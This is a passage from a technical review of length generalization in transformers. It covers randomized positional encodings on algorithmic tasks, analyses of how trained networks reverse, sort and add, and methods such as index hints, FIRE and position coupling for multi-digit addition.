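The remaining errors can't be due to indices that never occurred in training. They also don't show that short strings are too little to learn from, because Delétang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a memory tape on the same lengths, and its best runs scored 100.0% on Stack Manipulation, Duplicate String, Cycle Navigation, Odds First and Binary Addition. However, that network could jump along its tape by exactly the length of the input, which nearly solves Duplicate String by itself. Lee (2025), in *Position as Probability*,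 objects to this advantage because it gives the network a length signal from outside.

### Tasks that hardly change

Parity Check gains 0.7 points, Compute Sqrt gains 0.9 and Binary Multiplication loses 0.1. The three modular arithmetic tasks gain between 2.4 and 3.9, and none gets above 35%. (Why parity stays at chance is a separate problem, which also affects transformers with familiar positions.)

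These results count against the hypothesis only if the networks had learned the tasks at the training lengths. If a network can't multiply two short numbers, its failure on long ones has nothing to do with length generalization. Delétang and colleagues say they trained the networks long enough to reach near-optimal performance on all tasks, though they mention that some networks remained imperfect on Compute Sqrt even for short inputs.

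More recent results are less encouraging. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, trained four-layer causal transformers on the same fifteen tasks, with a training length of 256. All three modular arithmetic tasks stayed at chance with every encoding. On Binary Multiplication and Compute Sqrt, no answer was fully correct, even at the training length. These results don't necessarily carry over to the encoder, because the networks were causal and the inputs longer, but they make it plausible that some of these tasks are too hard for a shallow transformer at any length. Multiplication is the clearest candidate, since the number of steps in the usual procedure grows with the square of the input length.

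Delétang and colleagues also tried larger transformers and more training data, but neither made the ordinary networks generalize. The failures on tasks such as reversal are therefore unlikely to come from too little training.

### Best runs and typical runs

The best of 30 runs shows whether a network can learn a task, but it is a much weaker guide to how any one training run will turn out. For Reverse String with randomized relative positions, the best run scored 95.1% but the mean over seeds was 77.1%, so a typical run fell well short of solving the task.

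The ordinary networks also look worse by this measure. For reversal, Delétang and colleagues give a mean of 56.1% and a best score of 62.3%. The gain from randomized positions is 21 points between the means and 33 between the best runs. Even a 21-point gain is large and hard to attribute to lucky seeds.

For the two tasks that ordinary networks had already solved, the gap between the best run and the mean is even wider. On Bucket Sort, the best run scored 91.9% and the mean was 35.7%, with a standard deviation of 23.1. On Even Pairs, the best run scored 96.4% and the mean was 67.7%. Ordinary relative encodings "solve" these tasks under the 90% rule because their best runs passed that threshold, but most runs did not reach it.

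Averaging over lengths also hides how errors are distributed across them. A score of 95.1% on reversal could come from a network that learned an unreliable version of the rule and gets about 5% of symbols wrong at every length. Its 500-symbol answers would contain around 25 errors each and would almost never be entirely correct. The same score could also come from a network that learned a reliable version with a limited range, answering perfectly up to length 455 and guessing beyond it.

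Lee makes a related criticism of the per-token measure, that guessing already earns about 50% on binary outputs, and uses exact-match accuracy instead. The objection is fair for reversal, duplication and addition, but it doesn't affect the seven tasks with one-symbol answers, including Missing Duplicate, where the two measures are the same. Lévy and colleagues prefer per-token accuracy because exact match penalizes long answers so heavily that it can obscure trends. The per-token measure is useful here because partial improvements help show whether position values contribute to the failure, but exact match is a better test of whether a network has learned an algorithm.

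### Differences between the encodings

Averaging each encoding's best scores over all fifteen tasks gives the following:

| Encoding | Ordinary | Randomized | Gain, in points | Gain without Even Pairs and Bucket Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 51.2 | 65.8 | 15 | 16 |
| RoPE | 42.6 | 62.2 | 20 | 14 |
| Sinusoidal | 42.1 | 60.3 | 18 | 12 |
| ALiBi | 47.2 | 57.0 | 10 | 6 |
| Learned | 41.2 | 54.7 | 13 | 6 |

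Among the randomized encodings, the relative one scores highest and the learned one lowest. RoPE improves the most over its ordinary version, but much of that improvement comes from Even Pairs and Bucket Sort, where the ordinary relative encoding had little room to improve. Across the other thirteen tasks, the relative encoding improves the most.

The mean of the five gains is about 15 points, larger than the headline figure of 12.0. The headline figure compares the best randomized encoding with the best ordinary encoding, and the best ordinary encoding varies from task to task. For someone who has already settled on one encoding, the gain for that encoding is more relevant.

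The relative encoding probably succeeds partly because the same distances recur so often in training. The sign of the distance also shows whether one token comes before or after another.

The learned encoding has neither advantage, so the network has to learn the order of the 2,048 rows from examples. It learns the order well enough for Even Pairs, which mostly requires recognizing very low and very high indices. On Reverse String, Duplicate String and Odds First it scores 52.7% to 53.0%, again the score from writing the more common symbol everywhere. Training had covered every row, so familiar indices alone did not raise accuracy above that level on these tasks.

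The encodings differ even more on Missing Duplicate. The sinusoidal and learned encodings stay near 52%, while ALiBi, RoPE and the relative encoding reach 79.7%, 88.7% and 100.0%, even though all five trained on the same range of indices. Removing unfamiliar values therefore seems necessary for success on this task but not sufficient, because the network must also be able to learn a useful comparison between positions.

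ALiBi gains little from randomized positions, and on six tasks it scores lower with them than without. On Cycle Navigation, its score drops from 37.6% to 29.8%. Two properties of ALiBi could explain the weak results, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Its fixed slopes make it sensitive to the change in spacing between short and long inputs, and its penalty on absolute distance doesn't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones.

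### Later use of the benchmark

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *DAPE*, tested an encoding that adjusts attention scores according to both content and position. They reused the tasks with the same training and test lengths and a range of 2048. Lee reports their accuracy on Binary Addition as 60.8%, below the 64.5% that Ruoss and colleagues reached with randomized relative positions.

The two studies from 2026 did not include randomized positions. He and Wu trained transformers with RoPE or no positional encoding and applied a stricter threshold of 99%. Nineteen runs met it on lengths 31 to 40, but none maintained it on lengths 41 to 500. The failure of standard transformers on longer sequences is therefore still easy to reproduce, but the gain from randomizing positions has been independently tested less on this benchmark.

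He and Wu also built a recurrent controller that looks things up in its memory by checking whether internal clocks have returned to an earlier state. It solved nine tasks, including Reverse String, Duplicate String, Stack Manipulation, Odds First and Binary Addition. For those five, they list the best published scores for transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) as ranging from 64.5% to 95.1%. The lowest score, on Binary Addition, and the highest, on Reverse String, are both randomized relative scores, so the 2023 results were still the benchmark in November 2026.

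### Training cost

An alternative to randomized positions is to train on long sequences. Ruoss and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Missing Duplicate task. Training with randomized positions on lengths up to 40 ran at 168.4 steps per second, while training on lengths up to 500 ran at 22.1. The network with randomized positions reached 90% accuracy 35.4 times faster.

Faster steps explain a factor of 7.6. The remaining factor of about 4.6 must come from needing fewer steps, so short strings were also easier to learn from. This is plausible, since each answer depends on one matching symbol and a short string has fewer candidates to search.

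The factor of 7.6 is much smaller than one might expect given that attention computation grows quadratically with sequence length. If all lengths up to the maximum are equally likely, the longer training inputs contain about 12 times as many tokens and 140 times as many pairs of tokens. Other computations and the fixed overhead of each step evidently take up much of the time in such a small network. The time saving per step could be larger for longer sequences, where attention makes up more of the total time.

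Missing Duplicate is also the most favourable task for this comparison, because randomized positions solve it completely. On the eleven tasks where the method never reaches 90% accuracy, its faster steps don't make it a substitute for training on long sequences if that accuracy is needed.

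## What the trained network computes

Because random numbering preserves only the order of the tokens, a network has to compare indices. It can identify the next token as the one with the nearest higher index, and the first or last token as the one with the lowest or highest index. If it writes indices into its output, it can also match an output token to the input token with the same index.

Some procedures need only a small change to work this way. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) gives hand-built weights for checking whether a string of 0s and 1s is sorted, with every 0 before every 1. One head gives the token with index $i$ and symbol $x_i$ the score $in-x_in^2$, where $n$ is the last token's index. This score is highest at the last 0. A second head uses the negative of that score, which is highest at the first 1. The network accepts the string if the two indices are consecutive.

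If the string 0011 has the indices 2, 5, 9 and 11, the heads still find the right tokens, at 5 and 9, but the network rejects the string because 9 isn't 5 + 1. Checking instead that the first of these two indices is lower than the second fixes this, and works for any increasing set of indices.

### Why fixed distances stop working

Trained networks often rely on fixed distances. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes transformers that copy in two steps. Heads in the first layer attend to the previous token. Heads in the second layer use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

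With ordinary numbering and a relative encoding, the first step only needs a high score at distance 1. When 40 tokens have indices drawn at random from 1 to 2048, the index exactly k before a given token's belongs to another token only about 2% of the time, whatever k is. If k is larger than 1, the number of tokens in between also changes from draw to draw.

The head can instead attend to the token with the nearest lower index. Suppose it excludes all higher indices and reduces the score of each lower one by β times its distance. The nearest token then gets $e^{\beta g}$ times the weight of the next nearest, where g is the gap between their indices. At a gap of 50, typical of 40-token training sequences, β = 0.046 is enough to give the nearest token ten times the weight. At a gap of 4, typical of 500-token test sequences, the same β gives a factor of only 1.2. A β of 2.3 would give at least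 a factor of ten at every gap, but gaps small enough to require it are rare in training.

### Copying, reversing and sorting by order

A network that writes its answer one token at a time copies a string by repeatedly finding the next higher index. If the tokens of 0110 have the indices 2, 5, 9 and 11, and the network has just copied the token at 5, it next copies the token at 9. To reverse a string, it starts at the highest index and works down. To sort, it searches the items' values in the same way and uses the indices only to break ties.

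The encoder that Ruoss and colleagues used has a harder problem, because it fills in all the blanks at once. The first blank needs the last symbol, the second blank needs the second-last, and so on. With ordinary numbering, the indices of a blank and its symbol always add up to 2n + 1 for a string of n symbols. With random numbering, a network could use a similar rule and pick the symbol whose index is as far below the boundary between symbols and blanks as the blank's index is above it. The random gaps make this rule inaccurate, and because the symbols are random, missing by even one place is no better than guessing. For L = 2048, the typical error in the middle of the answer is about 6 places for 40 symbols, 11 for 150 and 16 for 500.

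A network could find the exact answer by counting, using a version of the 1/t signal that Kazemnejad and colleagues constructed for causal transformers. If an earlier layer has marked the first blank and the last symbol, the r-th blank can get the value 1/r by averaging over itself and all earlier blanks. The r-th symbol from the end can get the same value by averaging over itself and all later symbols, and a later layer can then match the blank to the symbol. This only requires comparing indices, so it works for any increasing numbering, but on long strings the values for neighbouring counts again become too close to tell apart. Whether trained networks count this way is unknown.

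Favouring nearby tokens does not replace the ability to count. Ruoss and colleagues also tested geometric attention, a 2022 mechanism in which each token favours the nearest match, combined with an encoding of direction. Its best run scored 65.2% on Reverse String and 58.6% on Duplicate String. Both scores are slightly better than those of any ordinary encoding but well below those of the randomized relative encoding.

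Networks can also use content to find their place in the input. In one typical copying error that Shimizu and colleagues list, the input contained "J B J F", but their network, trained with random real-number positions, wrote "J F J F". A network with ordinary RoPE did the same. One would expect this mistake from a network that looks for what followed "J" elsewhere in the input, though it is only one example. Content helps much less with binary strings, where every short pattern recurs many times. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), transformers with standard encodings learned to copy binary strings of up to 100 symbols but did not reliably copy longer ones.

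### Inside a reversal network

Ruoss and colleagues examined the internals of two networks trained to reverse strings, one with the ordinary relative encoding and one with the randomized version. They ran each on 30 strings of 40 symbols and 30 strings of 150. Both networks were fully accurate at length 40. At length 150, the randomized network got 99.4% of symbols right and the ordinary one 59.6%.

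A score of 99.4% means about one wrong symbol per string. The network also can't be using the approximate rule of looking equally far on either side of the boundary, because that would miss by about 11 places at this length. Accuracy must fall on longer strings, though, since no run in the main experiment averaged more than 95.1% over lengths 41 to 500. If this network was one of those runs and scored at least 99.4% on strings shorter than 150, it averaged at most about 94% on longer ones.

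The researchers compared the network's activations (the vectors inside it) for 40-symbol strings and longer ones. In each layer, they found the two directions along which the activations for 40-symbol strings vary most and plotted the activations for both lengths along them. In the randomized network, the points for long and short strings overlapped strongly in every layer. In the ordinary network, the points for long strings moved away from those for short strings in layers 3 and 4 of five. The sinusoidal and learned encodings gave similar plots.

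The separation in the ordinary network is evidence of a change, but the overlap in the randomized one is weaker evidence that nothing changed. The plots show two dimensions out of 64, chosen for their spread on short strings. If long strings shift the activations along a direction where short strings barely vary, the plots can't show it. The plots also show each token separately, so they could look the same even if the relations between tokens had changed.

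Shimizu and colleagues give a reason to expect movement in such hidden directions. They calculated that the vectors of an ordinary sinusoidal encoding spread into more dimensions as the sequence gets longer. They think this disturbs dimensions that held only content during training. Drawing positions from a fixed range keeps the number of dimensions stable. They based the calculation on the encoding formula and did not check for the effect inside trained networks.

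The cause of the separation in layers 3 and 4 is also unclear. The relative encoding affects the attention scores in every layer, so unfamiliar distances are present from layer 1. They might cause small errors that build up, or larger ones that aren't visible in the first plots. Later layers would also have unusual activations if attention were on the wrong tokens for some other reason, such as a memorized shortcut.

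Each attention map has a row for every token and a column for every token it might attend to, and shows the largest weight given by any of the layer's eight heads. At length 40, both networks produced an X. Reversal would appear as one diagonal of the X, and attention to a token's own place as the other. At length 150, the X remained in the randomized network but broke down in the ordinary one, so the ordinary network fails at least partly because it attends to the wrong tokens. Taking the maximum over heads hides which head attends to which tokens, and a visible line doesn't show how much of each token's attention falls on it.

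### Small networks that write out their positions

Li and McClelland studied causal transformers with only one or two layers, which are easier to analyse. Each item had three features (shape, colour and texture), each with five possible values, and came with a random position index, which they call a label. The networks trained on sequences of at most 25 items and had to output both the items and their labels in the right order. The table gives accuracy on sequences of 26 to 50 items, averaged over four seeds. Item accuracy is the share of the three features that the network got right.

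| Task | Network | Positions | Items | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | one layer, one head | random labels | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | one layer, one head | random labels | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Sort by shape, colour, texture | one layer, one head | random labels | 76.5 | 51.8 |
| Sort | one layer, two heads | random labels | 91.0 | 78.0 |
| Sort | two layers, one head each | random labels | 99.6 | 98.4 |
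| Sort | two layers, one head each | ordinary, learned | 73.2 | 40.5 |
| Sort | two layers, one head each | ordinary, sinusoidal | 57.0 | 16.5 |

The results for copying and reversing show that a network can learn to search by order. The causal mask can also provide information about which tokens are neighbours, but *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* found that it appears only after the first attention layer. In a one-layer network, attention scores depend only on each token's own item and label, so the network must have used the labels to find the next item.

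The ordinary encodings are at a disadvantage in the label column. Positions 26 to 50 were never correct answers in training, so a network that never outputs them can score at most about 68%. The item column has no such limit, and the correct sorted order doesn't depend on the input order, yet item accuracy was much lower than with random labels. Unfamiliar positions may have disrupted the sorting, but they can't be the whole reason, since the networks with ordinary encodings also did worse at the training lengths.

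The successful sorting networks worked in two stages. The head in the first layer spread its attention over the unsorted items with the same shape as the current item. The head in the second layer then attended almost exclusively to the item that came next. This pattern appeared with every seed and on the longer sequences. One-layer networks learned which items tend to come first and last but failed on those in the middle.

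Li and McClelland also trained networks on six tasks at once: copying, reversing, two ways of sorting and two ways of grouping. They switched off individual heads in the best network, which had one head in the first layer and four in the second. Most heads contributed to several tasks and contributed equally to items and labels. Removing one particular head made little difference when the network received the correct previous item at each step, but improved accuracy when the network had to continue from its own output.

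The researchers then let the first layer attend only to a token that names the task, and the second layer only to the next correct item. Sorting and grouping still worked largely as before. The first layer of this network therefore didn't need to attend to other items of the same shape, unlike that of the network trained only on sorting. This shows that training with random labels allows more than one solution to the same task.

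Accuracy on whole sequences fell as the sequences got longer, although most outputs stayed at least 95% correct. Small error rates add up over a long sequence. If each label is right 98.4% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 labels are right only 45% of the time. These scores come from tests that supplied the correct previous item at every step. When the six-task networks continued from their own output, they became worse at predicting where the sequence should end.

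In copying and reversing, the labels were right even when item features were wrong. In sorting, the items were more accurate than the labels. In each case, the networks were better at the information they needed for the search. *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2023), the journal version of this work, measured this tendency directly and found that information that guides attention takes priority in the internal vectors over information that the network only has to read out. The label embeddings came to reflect order when the task required it.

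### Why learned labels worked in one study and not the other

Ruoss and colleagues call these labels equivalent to their randomized learned encoding, which reached only 52.9% on Reverse String, but apart from the encoding, the two experiments differ in almost every way.

| | Li and McClelland | Ruoss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to learn | 50 | 2,048 |
| Longest test relative to longest training sequence | 2 times | 12.5 times |
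| Network | causal, one layer, one head | encoder, five layers, eight heads each |
| Size of the vectors that a head compares | 184 | 8 |
| Output | one item and label at a time | all symbols at once, without labels |
| How often a given pair of labels occurs | about 13 sequences in every batch | one batch in about 1,900 |

With 50 labels and vectors of size 184, a head can represent a separate score for every pair of labels, and every pair occurs constantly in training, so the head could learn the order almost as a lookup table. With 2,048 labels and vectors of size 8, it needs a compact representation of order that also covers pairs that rarely occur in training.

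The change in spacing was also smaller in Li and McClelland's experiments. In a 25-item training sequence, half of all neighbouring labels are consecutive, so the network was often trained on the closely spaced labels found in longer sequences. Writing out the labels also helps, because each step starts from a known label and needs only the next one, whereas the encoder has to work out how each blank's place corresponds to a place in the string.

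No single difference seems to explain the failure. In the same encoder, the randomized learned encoding scored 99.5% on Bucket Sort, so a range of 2,048 labels didn't prevent it from learning a useful order. The randomized relative encoding scored 95.1% on Reverse String, so the encoder can reverse strings without writing out positions. Neither group tested the learned encoding while changing only one of these factors.

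### Finding the next larger number

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) analysed the search for the next larger number in detail. They trained two-layer causal transformers without a position encoding to sort 16 different integers drawn at random from a fixed range. These integers have the same statistics as randomized position indices and become more crowded in the same way as sequences get longer. Sorting them is much like copying a sequence by its random labels.

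All the networks sorted 16 numbers perfectly, but they had learned two different algorithms. In some, removing the second layer's attention made no difference, and these single-stage networks failed on longer sequences. In others, removing it reduced the share of fully correct outputs to around zero, and these two-stage networks generalized almost perfectly.

The single-stage networks couldn't sort runs of consecutive integers. The sequences were no longer than those in training and every number had appeared in training, so the spacing alone caused the failure. Such runs almost never occur in training, but small gaps between numbers become common in longer sequences. A network with randomized positions could fail for the same reason, even though it was trained on every index.

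The two-stage networks handle crowded numbers better partly because the first layer mostly deals with small gaps and the second with large ones. At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to supply an upper limit for the next number, so the second layer can search a narrower range. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a different number, the second layer's choice usually stayed between the current number and that one. At eight times the training length, the first layer of a two-stage network gave noticeable weight to about 3 numbers on average, compared with about 9 in a single-stage network.

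Which algorithm a network learned depended on its random starting weights. When these had the same scale in both layers, 26 of 100 networks learned the two-stage algorithm. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. A similar split could explain why Ruoss and colleagues' reversal networks varied so much between seeds, though that is a guess.

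The comparison with randomized positions is closest for learned labels, which also start with no built-in order. Using both layers isn't always an advantage. When the task was to find the smallest number, the equivalent of finding the first token by its index, single-stage networks generalized better. Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer sequences.

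## Integer addition

Addition requires a network to find two earlier symbols for each symbol of the answer, while reversing a string requires only one. The two symbols are the digits with the same place value (units, tens and so on), which the network must add together with any carry. This addition has only 200 cases, because there are ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, and short sums contain all of them. Locating the digits is harder, because their distance from the answer depends on how long the numbers are.

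If both numbers have n digits and all numbers are written units first, each digit of the answer comes n + 1 places after the matching digit of the second number and 2n + 2 places after the matching digit of the first. These distances are 41 and 82 for 40-digit numbers, and 101 and 202 for 100-digit numbers. A network that has learned the right distances only for lengths up to 40 can't add 41-digit numbers.

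In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a programming language limited to operations that transformers learn easily. Its programs can compare two indices or step from one index to the next, but can't do other arithmetic with indices, such as finding the middle of the input. Addition in the usual notation needs that kind of arithmetic. Consistent with the proposal, the group's networks did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training.

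Unfamiliar position indices probably don't explain this failure, because the group packed many examples into each training input and shifted the input by a random amount, which trained the embeddings of all positions. It's also unclear whether random indices would help, because a network given only the order of the tokens has to count to pair up the digits.

### Reversed digits and index hints

Writing the sum differently can make it easier for a network. The table shows 653 + 49 = 702 in four formats, with extra zeros so that all three numbers have four digits.

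| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0653+0049=0702 |
| Reversed | 3560+9400=2070 |
| Standard with index hints | a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2 |
| Reversed with index hints | a3b5c6d0+a9b4c0d0=a2b0c7d0 |

A causal network writes its answer from left to right. In the standard format, it has to start with the highest digit, which can depend on a carry from the units. For example, 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1000. In the reversed format, each step needs only two input digits and the carry from the step before. The text doesn't show the carry, but the network can infer it. If two digits add up to 9 and the answer has a 0 in that place, a carry must have come in, so another must go out.

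Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints, which are letters placed before the digits, with the same letter marking the same place value in each number. After writing "c" in the answer, the network can look for the earlier c's and read the digits that follow them. It can do this with the two-step circuit that transformers use for copying, so it no longer has to rely on a distance that changes with the length of the numbers.

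During training, the hints start at a random point in a fixed list of letters. Otherwise the letters for the highest digits of long numbers would be as unfamiliar to the network as high position indices. But hints double the length of the text, and the network has to write them as well as the digits.

### From 40 digits to 100

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined reversed digits and index hints with randomized positions and the FIRE position encoding. They trained a causal transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million additions of numbers with 1 to 40 digits. The best of ten runs had an exact-match accuracy above 98% on 100-digit numbers, which are 2.5 times as long as the longest training numbers. The ratio in the 2023 work on index hints was 1.5. With RoPE, KerpleLog or no position encoding, even the best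 runs became visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits.

Like ALiBi, KerpleLog and FIRE add a bias to the attention score of token j for token i. Chi, Ramadge and colleagues (2022), in *KERPLE*, defined the KerpleLog bias as

$$b(i,j)=-r_1\log(1+r_2|i-j|),$$

where training adjusts the positive numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$. The penalty always grows with distance, but more and more slowly.

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, introduced FIRE, which divides the distance by the current token's index. In its simplest form, the bias is $f\left((i-j)/i\right)$, where f is a small neural network. In a causal transformer, the input to f lies between 0 and 1 for inputs of any length. A token a quarter of the way back gives 0.25 whether i is 80 or 800. The full version is

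$$b(i,j)=f\left(\frac{\log(c(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\max(T,i)+1)}\right),$$

with learned values for c and T. The logarithms make differences between nearby tokens larger. The threshold T keeps the divisor constant early in the input, where exact distances matter more.

Randomized positions made FIRE much more accurate on long sums and KerpleLog much less accurate. Without index hints, none of the four encodings generalized to longer sums, and FIRE and NoPE did badly even on 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on.

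Without hints, networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits often summed digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit numbers. The researchers then tried writing each pair of matching digits side by side in the input, but this didn't improve length generalization because the errors moved to neighbouring places in the answer.

### Why randomized positions help FIRE and harm KerpleLog

Judging from the two formulas, the reason may be that randomized positions stretch distances, though Yongchao Zhou and colleagues did not test this. If the mean gap is 10, a token 200 places back is at a distance of about 2,000. With $r_1=r_2=1$, KerpleLog then reduces that token's weight relative to the current token, before normalization, from 1/201 to about 1/2001. The digits needed for addition are often far back, so this would make them harder to attend to.

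FIRE should be less sensitive to stretching because multiplying all the indices by 10 leaves (i − j)/i unchanged. In the full formula this is only roughly true, and less accurate for nearby tokens. FIRE can also learn to favour distant tokens, while KerpleLog can only favour near ones.

This explanation is incomplete. Because of KerpleLog's logarithm, stretching reduces the weights of all distant tokens by nearly the same factor, so their relative weights hardly change. The explanation also fits poorly with another experiment, in which the researchers inserted filler tokens at random between the digits. This also stretches distances, but it slightly helped KerpleLog and clearly harmed FIRE.

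FIRE's improvement is also only weak evidence that unfamiliar position values caused the original failure, even though its function f only receives inputs from 0 to 1. The training inputs were 2,048 tokens long and contained many sums, while a 100-digit sum with hints takes only about 600 tokens. Unless the numbering restarted with each sum, ordinary training already covered every index and distance in the test.

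The matching digits, however, were about 400 tokens apart in 100-digit sums, compared with at most about 165 in training. Randomized positions may help FIRE by varying these distances from batch to batch, which stops the network from relying on them. The researchers similarly say they use the method to avoid overfitting to particular indices and the differences between them.

Nevermann and Gros (2026) found in *Distance generalization in transformers* that transformers can fail when the distance between related tokens is new, even if the input length is not. Their networks had to repeat ten tokens after a delay, and the inputs were 256 tokens long in both training and testing. Networks trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens had high accuracy in that range but lower accuracy at other delays. The drop was largest with RoPE and smallest with no positional encoding.

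### Differences between runs

The 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums is far from typical. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) give the range as near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

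The order of the training data mattered too. In a test of three sets of starting weights with five data orders each, accuracy varied widely even between runs with the same starting weights, though some sets did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell after the training loss had come close to zero. Results on short sums therefore don't show which network will generalize.

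Making the network larger didn't solve the problem. A network with 5 million parameters reached 80% at 100 digits and did better than one with 268 million. More weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting, made good runs only slightly more likely.

Errors were about equally common in digits with and without a carry, so carries were not the main difficulty. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit.

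Long chains of carries are rare in random sums. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Hattie Zhou and colleagues tested 50-digit sums in which the carry runs through the whole number. With index hints and a reversed answer, most networks trained on more than 40 digits got these sums right. With the answer in standard order, none generalized unless trained on an even mix of short and long carry chains.

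### Giving matching digits the same index

In May 2024, two groups put the information from index hints into the position indices themselves. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits with the same place value the same index. For 653 + 49 = 702, with only the answer reversed, the numbering could be:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
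| Index | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The three units digits (3, 9 and 2) all have index 8. During training, the starting index (6 here) is random, so that the network learns an embedding for every index it will need on longer sums. At test time, the starting index is fixed.

McLeish and colleagues used almost the same method and called it Abacus embeddings. They reversed all three numbers and numbered the digits in each, starting from the units digit. During training, the count started at a random number from 1 to k, usually with k = 100, and all the numbers in a batch shared the same start. At test time it started at 1. They took the idea from randomized positions but kept the indices consecutive, so the indices of neighboring digits within a number differ by 1 in both training and testing.

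Both methods generalized much further than index hints. The table gives the longest sums that networks could compute reliably. The result for FIRE with hints and randomized positions is from the best run, while the result for position coupling is from the median run, with a threshold of 95% exact-match accuracy.

| Longest numbers in training | FIRE, hints and randomized positions | Position coupling |
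|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

Cho and colleagues tested these networks only up to 200 digits, so the last two results for position coupling could be underestimates. In a separate experiment, networks trained on up to 160 digits could solve 500-digit sums.

McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. A standard 16-layer transformer with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% of sums completely right, averaged over three runs and all lengths from 21 to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they also fed the input into later layers and used the same layers more than once.

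Cho and colleagues proved that when matching digits share an index, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can add numbers whose maximum length grows exponentially with the embedding size. By their formula, embeddings of size 64 are enough for numbers with more than 8 million digits.

A trained one-layer network had similar attention patterns. One head attended to the two digits to be added, and the other to the three digits one place lower, which show whether there is a carry. Networks with six layers generalized slightly worse than shallower ones, perhaps because they had learned shortcuts.

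### What the random start contributes

A random start is necessary here because the embeddings come from a learned table. With 20-digit training numbers and k = 101, the highest index an input digit can get is 120. Five networks trained this way were at least 95% accurate on sums of up to 120 digits. With k at 25, 50 or 75, generalization stopped at shorter lengths. Indices not seen in training do limit the length of the sums these networks can handle.

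The highest indices are also rare in training. With numbers of up to 40 digits and k = 175, an input digit gets index 214 only if the number has all 40 digits and the start is 175. That makes index 214 about 820 times rarer than an index in the middle of the range. McLeish and colleagues found that the networks had trouble using it. Randomized positions avoid this problem because they cover the range evenly.

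A random start is not enough without shared indices. Cho and colleagues also trained networks with a random start but a different index for every token. These networks failed to generalize to longer sums, even though training covered the whole range of indices. Networks with no position encoding also failed.

Plain randomized positions have the same weakness. The units digit might get index 17 in one number, 903 in the other and 1,650 in the answer, and nothing about these indices links the three digits. This may help explain why Ruoss and colleagues scored no higher than 64.5% on Binary Addition.

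The difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to shared indices, because the encoder Ruoss and colleagues used also had to fill in the entire answer at once and was tested on a larger increase in length. Cho and colleagues made a closer comparison using copying and reversing. A one-layer network with shared indices, trained on up to 40 digits, was almost perfect at 300, while a six-layer network with only a random starting position failed on strings even slightly longer than those in training.

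Shared indices work so well because whoever designs the numbering has already matched the digits. The results therefore show that matching was a large part of the difficulty, but not that the networks learned to match digits themselves. The designer also has to know the structure of the task in advance.

The benefit doesn't extend to other kinds of length either. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. Abacus embeddings scored 68.6% and FIRE 55.3% when the numbers had up to 30 digits, but Abacus embeddings scored 9.7% and FIRE 21.4% when the lists had up to 30 numbers instead.

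### Addition without randomized positions

Networks can also learn to add longer numbers without randomized positions. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to write out each step of the sum, copying the remaining digits and updating the result each time. Some of its attention heads could attend only to the nearest few tokens, and the others had no position encoding. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Results still varied across five runs, but less than those of Yongchao Zhou and colleagues.

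This network never processed an input longer than those in training. The steps for a 100-digit sum take up about 16,000 tokens, but the network used a sliding window of 500 tokens, the same length as in training. Each step is about 200 tokens long, so the window always had room for the previous one. The window avoids both attention dispersion and unfamiliar position values, so we can't tell from the result which of the two would otherwise have caused errors.

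Other methods change the amount of computation or the training data. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that repeat their layers more often for longer problems, and this improved results on addition, copying and parity. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports robust length generalization on addition and multiplication, in both binary and decimal, and results improved with longer training. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies whether training on a related task with longer inputs helps a network generalize on the main task. Nevermann and Gros tried a similar approach with their two copying tasks, and the second task sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

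Researchers were still developing randomized positions in 2026, among them Shimizu and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues.

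## Shifts, blocks and real-valued positions

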